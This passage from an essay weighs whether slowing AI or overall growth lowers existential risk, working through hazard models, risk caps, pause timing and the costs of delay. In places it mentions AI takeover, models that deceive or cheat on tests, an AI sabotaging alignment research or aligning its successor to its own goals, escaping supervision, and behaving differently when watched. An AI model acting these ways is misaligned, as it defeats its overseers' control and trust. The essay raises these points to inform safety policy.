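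Slowing the whole economy is therefore a very expensive way to delay AI that is already close. The world would give up 9 percent of its yearly output for less than a month of delay, while the AI Futures Project's tenfold cut in research compute would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about nine years.

### Does slow growth favour safety work?

Even a short delay could be good or bad, depending on which kind of research benefits more from growth. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this question in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (June 2013). FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably does what is good for people.

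Yudkowsky thought that making AI friendly would take a long chain of insights, each building on the one before, so ten times as many researchers would not finish the work ten times as fast. He thought unfriendly AI was easier to split into pieces that people could develop in parallel, and that it gained more from raw computing power. He therefore expected economic growth, which brings more researchers and computers, to speed up unfriendly AI more than the work of making AI friendly. He would have preferred the deadline for making AI friendly to fall in 2055 instead of 2035.

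He wanted to know whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up growth. He did not propose holding back the world economy, because he expected such attempts to have tiny effects and often to be risky.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that speeding up everything equally makes no difference, so the answer depends on what does not speed up in proportion to technology, such as wars, accidents, natural disasters and ageing. A faster-growing world would go through fewer wars before any given invention, and its researchers would learn more before they grew old. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would also have fewer years to think at each stage. The two did not settle the matter, partly because Yudkowsky took seriously a scenario in which a single AI project improves itself extremely fast, which Christiano considered unlikely.

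Grace's reply, *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), accepts that safety work needs long chains of insight but draws the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done side by side, which helps the work Yudkowsky was worried about. The argument fails if growth mainly brings more people into AI. Many people have entered the field since 2013, but probably because AI was succeeding rather than because the world was richer.

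Other readers doubted that general growth controlled the pace of AI at all. One pointed out that the investor Peter Thiel considered computing the exception to the stagnation Yudkowsky was hoping for. Another noted that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up research with military uses. These objections have held up best. If five bad years for the world economy give safety researchers less than an extra month, it hardly matters whether growth helps their work or their competitors' work more.

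### Why standing still is not safe

A general slowdown also affects dangers that have nothing to do with AI. The world already has nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, and these create state risk for as long as nobody finds a way to make them less dangerous. New inventions add step risk. If F is the level of technology, the total hazard over the whole course of progress is

H = ∫h(F)t′(F)dF + ∫k(F)dF.

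Here h(F) is the state hazard per year at level F, t′(F) is the number of years the world takes to advance by one unit from that level, and k(F) is the step hazard of that advance. The integrals add up both hazards over every level the world passes through. As before, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If all progress runs at half speed, t′ doubles at every level, and so does the first integral. The second integral does not contain t′, so it stays the same. The world makes the same advances, but later, and spends twice as long exposed to the dangers at each level.

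Suppose that at the current speed the world faces a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 0.3 percent a year for another 50, after which better technology makes it safe. The two periods add 0.05 and 0.15 to the total hazard, and new inventions along the way add a step hazard of 0.1.

| Speed of all progress | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
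| Doubled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Halved | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 39% |

Under a permanent halt, by contrast, the world never takes the remaining steps, so it never enters the more dangerous second period. But its risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent a year forever. After 300 years H reaches 0.3, the same as at the current speed, and it keeps growing, so catastrophe is certain eventually.

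The most thorough analysis of this problem, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high. The simplest model in their December 2024 version contains only state risk, meaning that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for its total over time to be finite, faster progress always reduces that total. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain anyway, so a temporary burst of progress does no harm in the long run. To illustrate, they imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if that happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

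The argument is about the very long run. In the invented example, the halted world has accumulated less danger than the growing one throughout the first 300 years, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren could reasonably choose the halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. In their model, concern for the distant future is a reason to go faster, which is the reverse of what many people expect.

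### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far nothing in the model explains why technology would ever make the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The planner lets people consume a share x of what the economy could provide. The yearly hazard is

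c × A^a × x^b,

where c, a and b are constants. Better technology raises the hazard, and consuming a smaller share lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger than a. This means that a society could make itself steadily safer if it held its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety.

A poor society values extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts growing danger in return for it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a shape economists call a *Kuznets curve*. They have described a similar curve for pollution, which tends to worsen as a country industrialises and improve once its people are richer. The economist Charles Jones relies on the same effect in his work on the trade-off between growth and risk.

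The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls by

(b − a)(γ − 1)g / (b + γ − 1)

a year, where g is the growth rate of technology. Doubling g makes the hazard fall twice as fast. If γ is 1 or less, people never lose enough of their appetite for consumption, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1.

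They illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It assumes 2 percent growth, γ = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 2. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises by 2 percent a year until around 2050. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe from today onwards is about 65 percent.

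A sudden jump of ten years in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips the danger of those ten years. By the same reasoning, halting all progress for ten years would add 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to H and lower the chance of survival by a little over half a percentage point. The reduction is small, so anyone who believed that a ten-year halt would prevent a serious danger could still favour one.

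A permanent slowdown is much worse. With these numbers, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth at any constant rate meets that condition, but improvement by a fixed amount each year does not, because society would never get rich fast enough to make itself safe.

Expected growth also improves safety today. People who expect a richer future have more to lose, so the planner spends more on protecting it. A credible announcement of slower growth would reduce that spending.

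The claim that wealth leads to caution has some support outside the model. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the data broadly consistent with societies increasingly putting safety ahead of growth. But most of the dangers they have experience with, such as pollution and unsafe workplaces, harm people gradually and visibly, so societies can respond after noticing the damage, which they couldn't do after an existential catastrophe.

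### When speed itself adds danger

The formula for H assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast the world takes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption and make a step's hazard per year proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Since faster progress also finishes each step sooner, the hazard of the whole step is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed cancels out and the formula above holds. If ζ is greater than 1, perhaps because inspectors cannot watch many new experiments at once, going slower makes each step safer.

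The safest speed then balances state risk against step risk. Let s be the speed of progress compared with today's, and suppose ζ = 2. If the state hazard at today's speed totals S and the step hazard totals K, then

H = S/s + Ks,

which is smallest when s = √(S/K). With the S of 0.2 and K of 0.1 from the table, the safest speed is about 1.4 times today's. If K were 0.8 instead, the safest speed would be half of today's, and slowing down to it would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 55 percent.

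In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that step risk can limit the safest growth rate but never reduces it to zero while any state risk remains. That rate can still be far below the current one, as the example with K = 0.8 shows. The conclusion therefore doesn't refute calls to slow down, although the business newsletter 2PM, which quotes the passage in *Strategy* (2026), takes it that way.

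Safety spending again strengthens the case for speed, because fast progress makes the current year more dangerous and so gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below 5, provided society has already begun to give up consumption for safety. Before that point, ζ has to be below 1 for the acceleration to lower total risk.

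Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this result depends on whether one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects against every laboratory in a city, however many there are, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim to have studied step risk thoroughly, and they expect that faster progress would increase it in other plausible models.

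### What could reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple case in which speeding up technology is fatal. Suppose the hazard at time t is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. Technology always adds danger, while something independent of it makes the world safer each year. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard over all time adds up to 2 units. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.9, the total is 10 units. If A grows in proportion to time or faster, the total is infinite and nobody survives.

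The "something else" might be trust between countries, or the experience officials gain by regulating a technology for years. Christiano's argument has the same structure but uses harmful examples, such as wars. If wars are as likely in any given year however fast technology advances, getting through a dangerous period quickly leaves less time for one to start. Whether a general slowdown makes the world safer therefore depends heavily on whether the things that don't slow down with technology mostly help or mostly hurt. Nobody has a good estimate of this. Diplomacy and lawmaking are slow, which is a reason to slow technology down, but trust between countries can also collapse during a long wait.

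A government may also fail to act like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. One reader of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), objected that rivalry drives the risk more than the level of consumption does. During the Cold War, for example, the richest country built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. If wealth does not make rivals more careful, growth still shortens each dangerous period, but a safe period may never follow.

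Another objection is that risk may be low today but very high at its future peak. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of AI, argues that speeding up would take the world from a fairly safe place to a very dangerous one. In the model, this is no reason to wait, because the world has to pass through the peak eventually and doing so more slowly is worse. The objection succeeds if people can lower the peak before they reach it, which the commenter suggests doing by moving resources into safety without reducing growth.

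*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay named after the mistaken belief that freezing technology would also freeze its dangers, accepts that stagnation is risky but argues that its risks could be larger or smaller than those of continued progress. That seems right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have shown that a permanent halt cannot be safe if existing technology is dangerous, but slower progress or a temporary halt could still reduce the total risk.

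### Slowing AI alone

*AI acceleration*, an issue of the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, applies the result directly to AI. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to AI's risks. This is correct for state risk. But if the steps themselves are dangerous, going faster doesn't avoid any of them, and it leaves safety researchers a quarter of the time to prepare for each one.

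The result also applies only when all technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace. They add that their analysis is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because faster growth makes the world safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

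In a general slowdown, AI safety research slows along with AI, so the world knows about as much about safety at each level of AI as it otherwise would have. That is why k(F) stays the same. If only AI capability slows, safety research can continue, and k can fall before the next step. But a pause in AI also prolongs exposure to existing dangers. At the simulation's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 0.01 to H. If the step hazard of advanced AI were 0.5, as in the earlier takeoff example, the pause would have to reduce it by only 2 percent to offset that increase.

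*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. This gives another break-even point, at which each year of delay adds as much to other risks as it takes away from the risk from AI. Delay is worthwhile below that point, which is ten times the yearly hazard in the simulation. Both figures are rough guesses. Nobody has measured the simulation's hazard, which matches one that the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2007 report on climate change.

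Alexander's worry about engineered pandemics during a long delay applies more to pausing AI alone than to slowing all technology, because biotechnology would keep advancing during an AI-only pause. Whether this raises the total risk depends on how well ordinary measures such as better vaccines work without help from a safe superintelligence.

If AI came to do most of the research in every field, stopping AI would also nearly stop technological progress as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about long halts would apply to a halt in AI. A pause could avoid much of this problem if it stopped companies from training more capable systems but let scientists keep using existing models, for example to develop vaccines and ways to detect disease.

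## What the extra time has to produce

How much slowing only AI reduces step risk depends on how quickly safety research leads to actual protection and whether methods that work on today's models still work on stronger ones.

### What researchers could learn in 2023 and now

Amodei thinks the people who made the early calls for a pause had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive people, cheat or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to solve those problems then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can observe the problems and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies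 spent it on alignment.

Earlier experience partly supports this argument. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and they mostly did theoretical work. But the argument covers only technical research. Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how society should use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have provided that time too.

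Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if companies succeed in using AI to speed up safety research. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international treaty.

Both sides could be right. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, using about a year carefully lowers the chance of takeover from 75 percent to 40 percent. That is the kind of large reduction Amodei hopes for, but almost nobody would accept the remaining risk.

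The available measures would also gain much less than a year or two. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposes as a starting point would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and expert-beating AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff period. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks adds only two or three days of delay because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

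### Whether to slow down early or late

If extra time is limited, it matters when it is used. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast by then, a month's pause would produce as much safety work as ten months would now.

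Carlsmith also expects AI to do much of the alignment work, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but points out that AI systems doing this work need time too. If the same systems make both capability research and safety research ten times as fast, safety research gets no more done before the next dangerous step, so it can get ahead only if capability research slows down.

One drawback of waiting for better AI assistants is that people may not be able to trust them. A model good enough to solve alignment might also be good enough to sabotage the research, or to align its successor with its own goals instead of its developers'. AI may also help least with the questions where people most need help, such as those of philosophy and long-term strategy. Training works best on tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as mathematics and programming, and these questions rarely provide it. An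 AI system could even set back work on them by arguing persuasively for bad ideas.

People also disagree about whether an early pause uses up the political will for a later one. If governments will tolerate only one short pause, they should save it for when it does the most good. But an early pause could make a second one easier, because inspectors would have practice and companies would know the rules. It could also make a second one harder if the public saw nothing useful come of the first.

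Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that nobody has much reason to believe a company's promise to stop later. A company that slows down now gives something up, which shows that it is serious and makes agreements with others easier. A last-minute pause might leave too little time to negotiate those agreements.

### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred way to time a slowdown is to limit risk directly. Under its proposal, several independent assessors would have employee-level access to each frontier company. They would forecast the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, because evidence of an irreversible disaster would come too late. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, for example a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

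The 1 percent comes from the worked example, where a 40 percent chance of takeover is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided among three companies over 18 months, this is slightly less than 0.01 per company per month. The group would set the maximum somewhat higher, since the early months are probably safer than average.

A risk of 1 percent a month is enormous by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the disaster would be much worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks even getting the risk down to 1 percent might be extremely difficult.

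A company could stay below a cap on risk in ways other than slowing down. It could use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, pay for closer monitoring, or withdraw a model that had tried to escape supervision. If it had strong evidence that its next model was safe, it could go ahead at full speed.

The group saw weaknesses in its own proposal. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund research that would help only years later.

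By the end of November 2026, the group's own blog had published an argument against using such a regime for now. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe. Assessors would have to make judgments without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so dangerous work might go ahead with official approval. Westover also compares waiting for assessors to find danger with driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected.

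Some of Westover's criticisms apply to a narrower rule than the one the AI Futures Project proposed. The narrower rule covers only the decision to deploy a particular model, so it wouldn't cover the risk that spies steal the model first. Assessors who judged a company's whole operation could count poor security as a risk. But both versions lack a reliable way to estimate risk. Westover would instead start with blunt limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, while scientists develop better ways to assess it.

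### How much safety research a cap requires

Even if assessors could measure risk perfectly, companies might not be able to stay below the cap without falling too far behind foreign rivals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. Gan's model covers the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A company divides its compute among capability research (50 percent at full speed), safety research (5 percent) and customers (45 percent). Its total compute doubles every six months.

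Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model. If F is the level of capability, the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

As before, h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard, here without any protection. Speed is how much capability the company gains per month. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves both kinds of danger.

Gan's model includes a figure for how much knowledge a month of research produces. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that its cap on risk would lower the chance of takeover from 75 to 40 percent, and treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. For the chance to drop that much, the cumulative hazard has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The company keeps operating its current AI model during the pause, which adds 0.018, so research has to reduce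 the rest to 0.493, or 36 percent of the original. This takes twelve monthly reductions of 8.3 percent, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity.

Putting more compute into safety speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. In the model, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by watching its models in use. The other half rises with the square root of the compute share. Raising the share from 5 to 100 percent therefore multiplies learning by only

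0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74.

The regulator promises that the hazard from the whole industry will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent per company, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit reflects the estimate that China would need about a year to catch up.

The minimum time needed to keep the first promise follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is 57 times the cap.
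2. Reducing it 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, or 4.05 units of S.
3. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay, so the two promises look compatible. But if safety research were half as productive, the minimum time needed would rise from 17.2 months to 34, and no policy could keep both promises. Productivity must be at least 57 percent of the fitted value (17.2 / 30) for both to be possible.

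Even that is optimistic, because a company that devoted all its compute to safety for 17 months would have none left for development.

### Learning first, then catching up

Gan's solution, *learn-then-replay*, relies on the growth of compute. For the first 12 months, the company puts everything into safety research and develops no stronger models. By the end of the year, its compute has quadrupled, so half of the original amount is now 12.5 percent of the total. The company can use that share to repeat its full-speed development path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late, and use the other 87.5 percent for safety.

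This works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, S rises by 1.96 in the first year and by 2.78 in the next 18 months, for a total of 4.74. The total must exceed 4.05 because the company is still making progress when it reaches the last milestone. At that point step hazard is as large as state hazard, and cancelling the extra danger takes one more halving. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, nobody knows whether another policy would succeed.

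At the 69 percent level, the chance of catastrophe under learn-then-replay is 8 percent. At full speed it is 75 percent with research at the fitted productivity, and it would be higher with weaker research. The cap alone would allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48. The chance under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the cap until near the end.

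This would leave customers without service for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose only 13 percent of the value, because most of the value comes later, when models are better and compute is far more plentiful. The model does not account for how hard it would be for any company to survive two and a half years without customers.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would allow a policy that takes much less from customers. If the regulator knew that productivity was no lower than the fitted value, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then divide its compute into 21 percent for capability, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent. If research turned out to be that productive,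 the policy with larger customer losses would reduce the chance to 2 percent.

### When a pause helps most in the model

Gan's model can also test the claim that slowing late is better. A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds removes more future hazard than the company creates by operating its current model for another month. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual amount of safety research, the saving is

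0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

The first term is the monthly gain in knowledge multiplied by all the remaining hazard, and the second is the risk added by waiting. The saving shrinks over time and becomes negative after month 15.9. By then, the current model is very dangerous and little of the takeoff is left for new knowledge to make safer.

This counts against waiting, but it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never become obsolete. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the freed research compute goes to safety:

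| Safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
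| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps only if later research is more productive and early results lose much of their value. Even then, waiting nine months gains just three percentage points, and starting after the danger has peaked could miss most of the benefit.

These results do not contradict Amodei about 2023, because the takeoff period begins only once AI can fully automate software engineering, and models at that stage would be far more informative than GPT-4 was. But they weaken the AI Futures Project's case for waiting until late in the takeoff to pause, because the pause could easily start too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

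Gan also compares the proposals across ten sets of assumptions about safety research and about how long the danger lasts, with most of the rules tuned to cost about a year of delay:

| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Early pause, with the freed compute going to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
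| Cap on monthly risk | From a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24 |
| Only older models may do AI research | From a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12 |

The cap has the best single result, but it is a gamble. The two rules that put compute into safety early reduce the danger in every version. Rules that mostly delay late progress do well when safety research improves along with models or compute. They also do well when the danger continues after the takeoff period, because safety knowledge gained at the last minute then remains useful for a long time.

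### How much rests on guesses

The main inputs to these calculations are all estimates or assumptions, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the three companies, the one-year lead, and the risk figures of 75 and 40 percent, which it offered only "for the sake of example". Gan tied the 40 percent figure to a 12-month pause and added the assumptions about the division of compute and diminishing returns.

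Small changes to the guesses can reverse the conclusion. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that its cap would lower the risk to 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would put productivity at little more than 40 percent of Gan's value. That is below the 57 percent minimum, so no policy could keep both promises.

If the cap stays fixed, a lower estimate of the danger means the hazard has to fall less. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and the median AI researcher in surveys gives 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. With a 25 percent risk at full speed and the cap left at 0.0492, the final hazard would have to fall 12-fold instead of 57-fold, which would take at least 10.5 months. Gan instead tightens the cap in proportion to the danger, which leaves the required productivity unchanged.

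Gan varied other assumptions. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, learn-then-replay would need only 59 percent of the fitted productivity, because the company would have longer to learn. But customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value, since they would get nothing for four of the five years. If half of all early knowledge became obsolete, learn-then-replay would need 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.2 times, and if research became three times as productive by the end, it would need 2.9 times. The minimum is also less informative in these cases, so a better policy might exist.

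If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because both would add state risk. A 12-month pause at the start would instead lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the company would resume with four times as much compute and move quickly through the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly, which people who worry about overhang would reject.

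No one has measured how productive safety research is, and doing so is difficult because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has never happened. Researchers can count how often a model cheats on a test before and after a new training method, but a model that cheats half as often is not necessarily half as likely to take over. It may only have learned to recognize when people are watching. Amodei's description of current models as an "almost endless gold mine" is a reason to expect faster progress than in 2023, but it includes no estimate of how much faster.

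The model does show which evidence would be most useful. A regulator needs to know only that productivity is above some minimum and that methods carry over to stronger AI models. Researchers could test the second point now, for example by planting the same kinds of hidden goals in weaker and stronger models, then checking whether a detection method developed on the weaker ones also works on the stronger ones.

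### Learning how dangerous the technology is

People can also use the extra time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, in which information arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, in which people find out by using or developing the technology on a larger scale. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, but learning by doing risks a harmful expansion that nobody can reverse.

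An invented example shows the difference. A technology has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, in which case each unit in use is worth 1 a year. Otherwise each unit does 3 worth of damage a year. On average a unit is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Society can install up to ten units, cannot remove them, and cares about two years. If it learns the truth, it does so at the end of the first year. The expected value over both years is:

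| Units in the first year | Truth emerges with time | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 4 | 4 |
| One | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| None | 8 | 2 |

If society can learn the truth by waiting, it should wait and then install all ten units if the news is good, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can learn the truth only through use, it gains no information by waiting, and the best plan is a small trial.

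A company might bear only a third of the damage. Each unit would then be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 a year to it, and installing ten at once would yield 12 over two years, so the company would rush even where society would do better to wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study how to regulate such a company when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how much of the harm it will ignore. They prove that the best policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period that changes as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only public information, and the company may go slower.

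The adaptive limit is "best" in the sense that its worst-case result for society is at least as good as any other policy's. The worst case for a policy is the company whose knowledge and motives would lead to the worst result under it. In outline, the proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can beat the regulator's own plan. A company that knows more might choose to go slower than the limit. But the company is keener to expand than society is, so anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for society to want the same. Its private knowledge can therefore only improve the result.

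A second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy, since governments often announce a rule and later have reasons to abandon it. When the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive limit both offers the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. A pause with a fixed date lacks this property, because good or bad news before the date may give the regulator a reason to change it.

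Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive limit is still the best policy when safety research can make a harmful technology safe over time. In their model, this happens more slowly as the technology's scale grows, so the regulator has another reason to go slowly. However, the proof covers a single company, with no rival country that keeps going while the regulator waits for news. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and knows how much harm each level would do if the technology proved dangerous.

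Economists who study only one kind of learning reach conflicting conclusions about how fast society should adopt a technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that adoption should be gradual. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans assumes that people discover harms by using AI, so delay postpones the discovery and faster adoption can reveal problems while there is time to fix them. Gans's argument is strongest when people can reverse adoption. In the invented example, if society could remove the units after a bad first year, installing all ten at once would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, more than any option in the table.

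Both kinds of learning matter for AI. Waiting longer in 2023 would not have revealed how OpenAI's agents would behave in the Hugging Face incident, because developers had to build capable agents first. They learned this without anyone being hurt and with minimal economic damage. But Amodei thinks a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control.

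Learning by doing therefore becomes less attractive as models get stronger, even if researchers learn more from each new model than from the last. This is a reason to let development continue while failures are small and to slow it before they become irreversible. Westover thinks the failures so far are already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. A pause would not end learning by doing entirely, because researchers could keep testing and using the models they already have.

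## What delay costs in growth and in lives

If transformative AI turns out to be safe, slowing it down postpones higher incomes and better medicine, and people who die in the meantime get neither. Economists have mostly studied how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for these benefits, but their models can also estimate the losses from delay.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

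In the simplest model of this choice, by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. Society should therefore run the AI until v reaches g/δ, then stop.

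Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. In that case v reaches 10 when c is 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

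Jones made up the 1 percent risk for illustration. At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, below the threshold of 6, so under the model society should not run the AI at all.

In a second version, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

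| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale the ceiling is 7, and the average American is already at 6. Longer life has no such ceiling, since a second century of good health is worth about as much as the first. It also directly offsets the danger from AI, because people who avoid dying of cancer gain years of life, which is also what people killed by AI lose.

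Jones leaves out safety research, which could make waiting better than either developing AI now or never developing it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would dispute.

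### Why another model is far stricter

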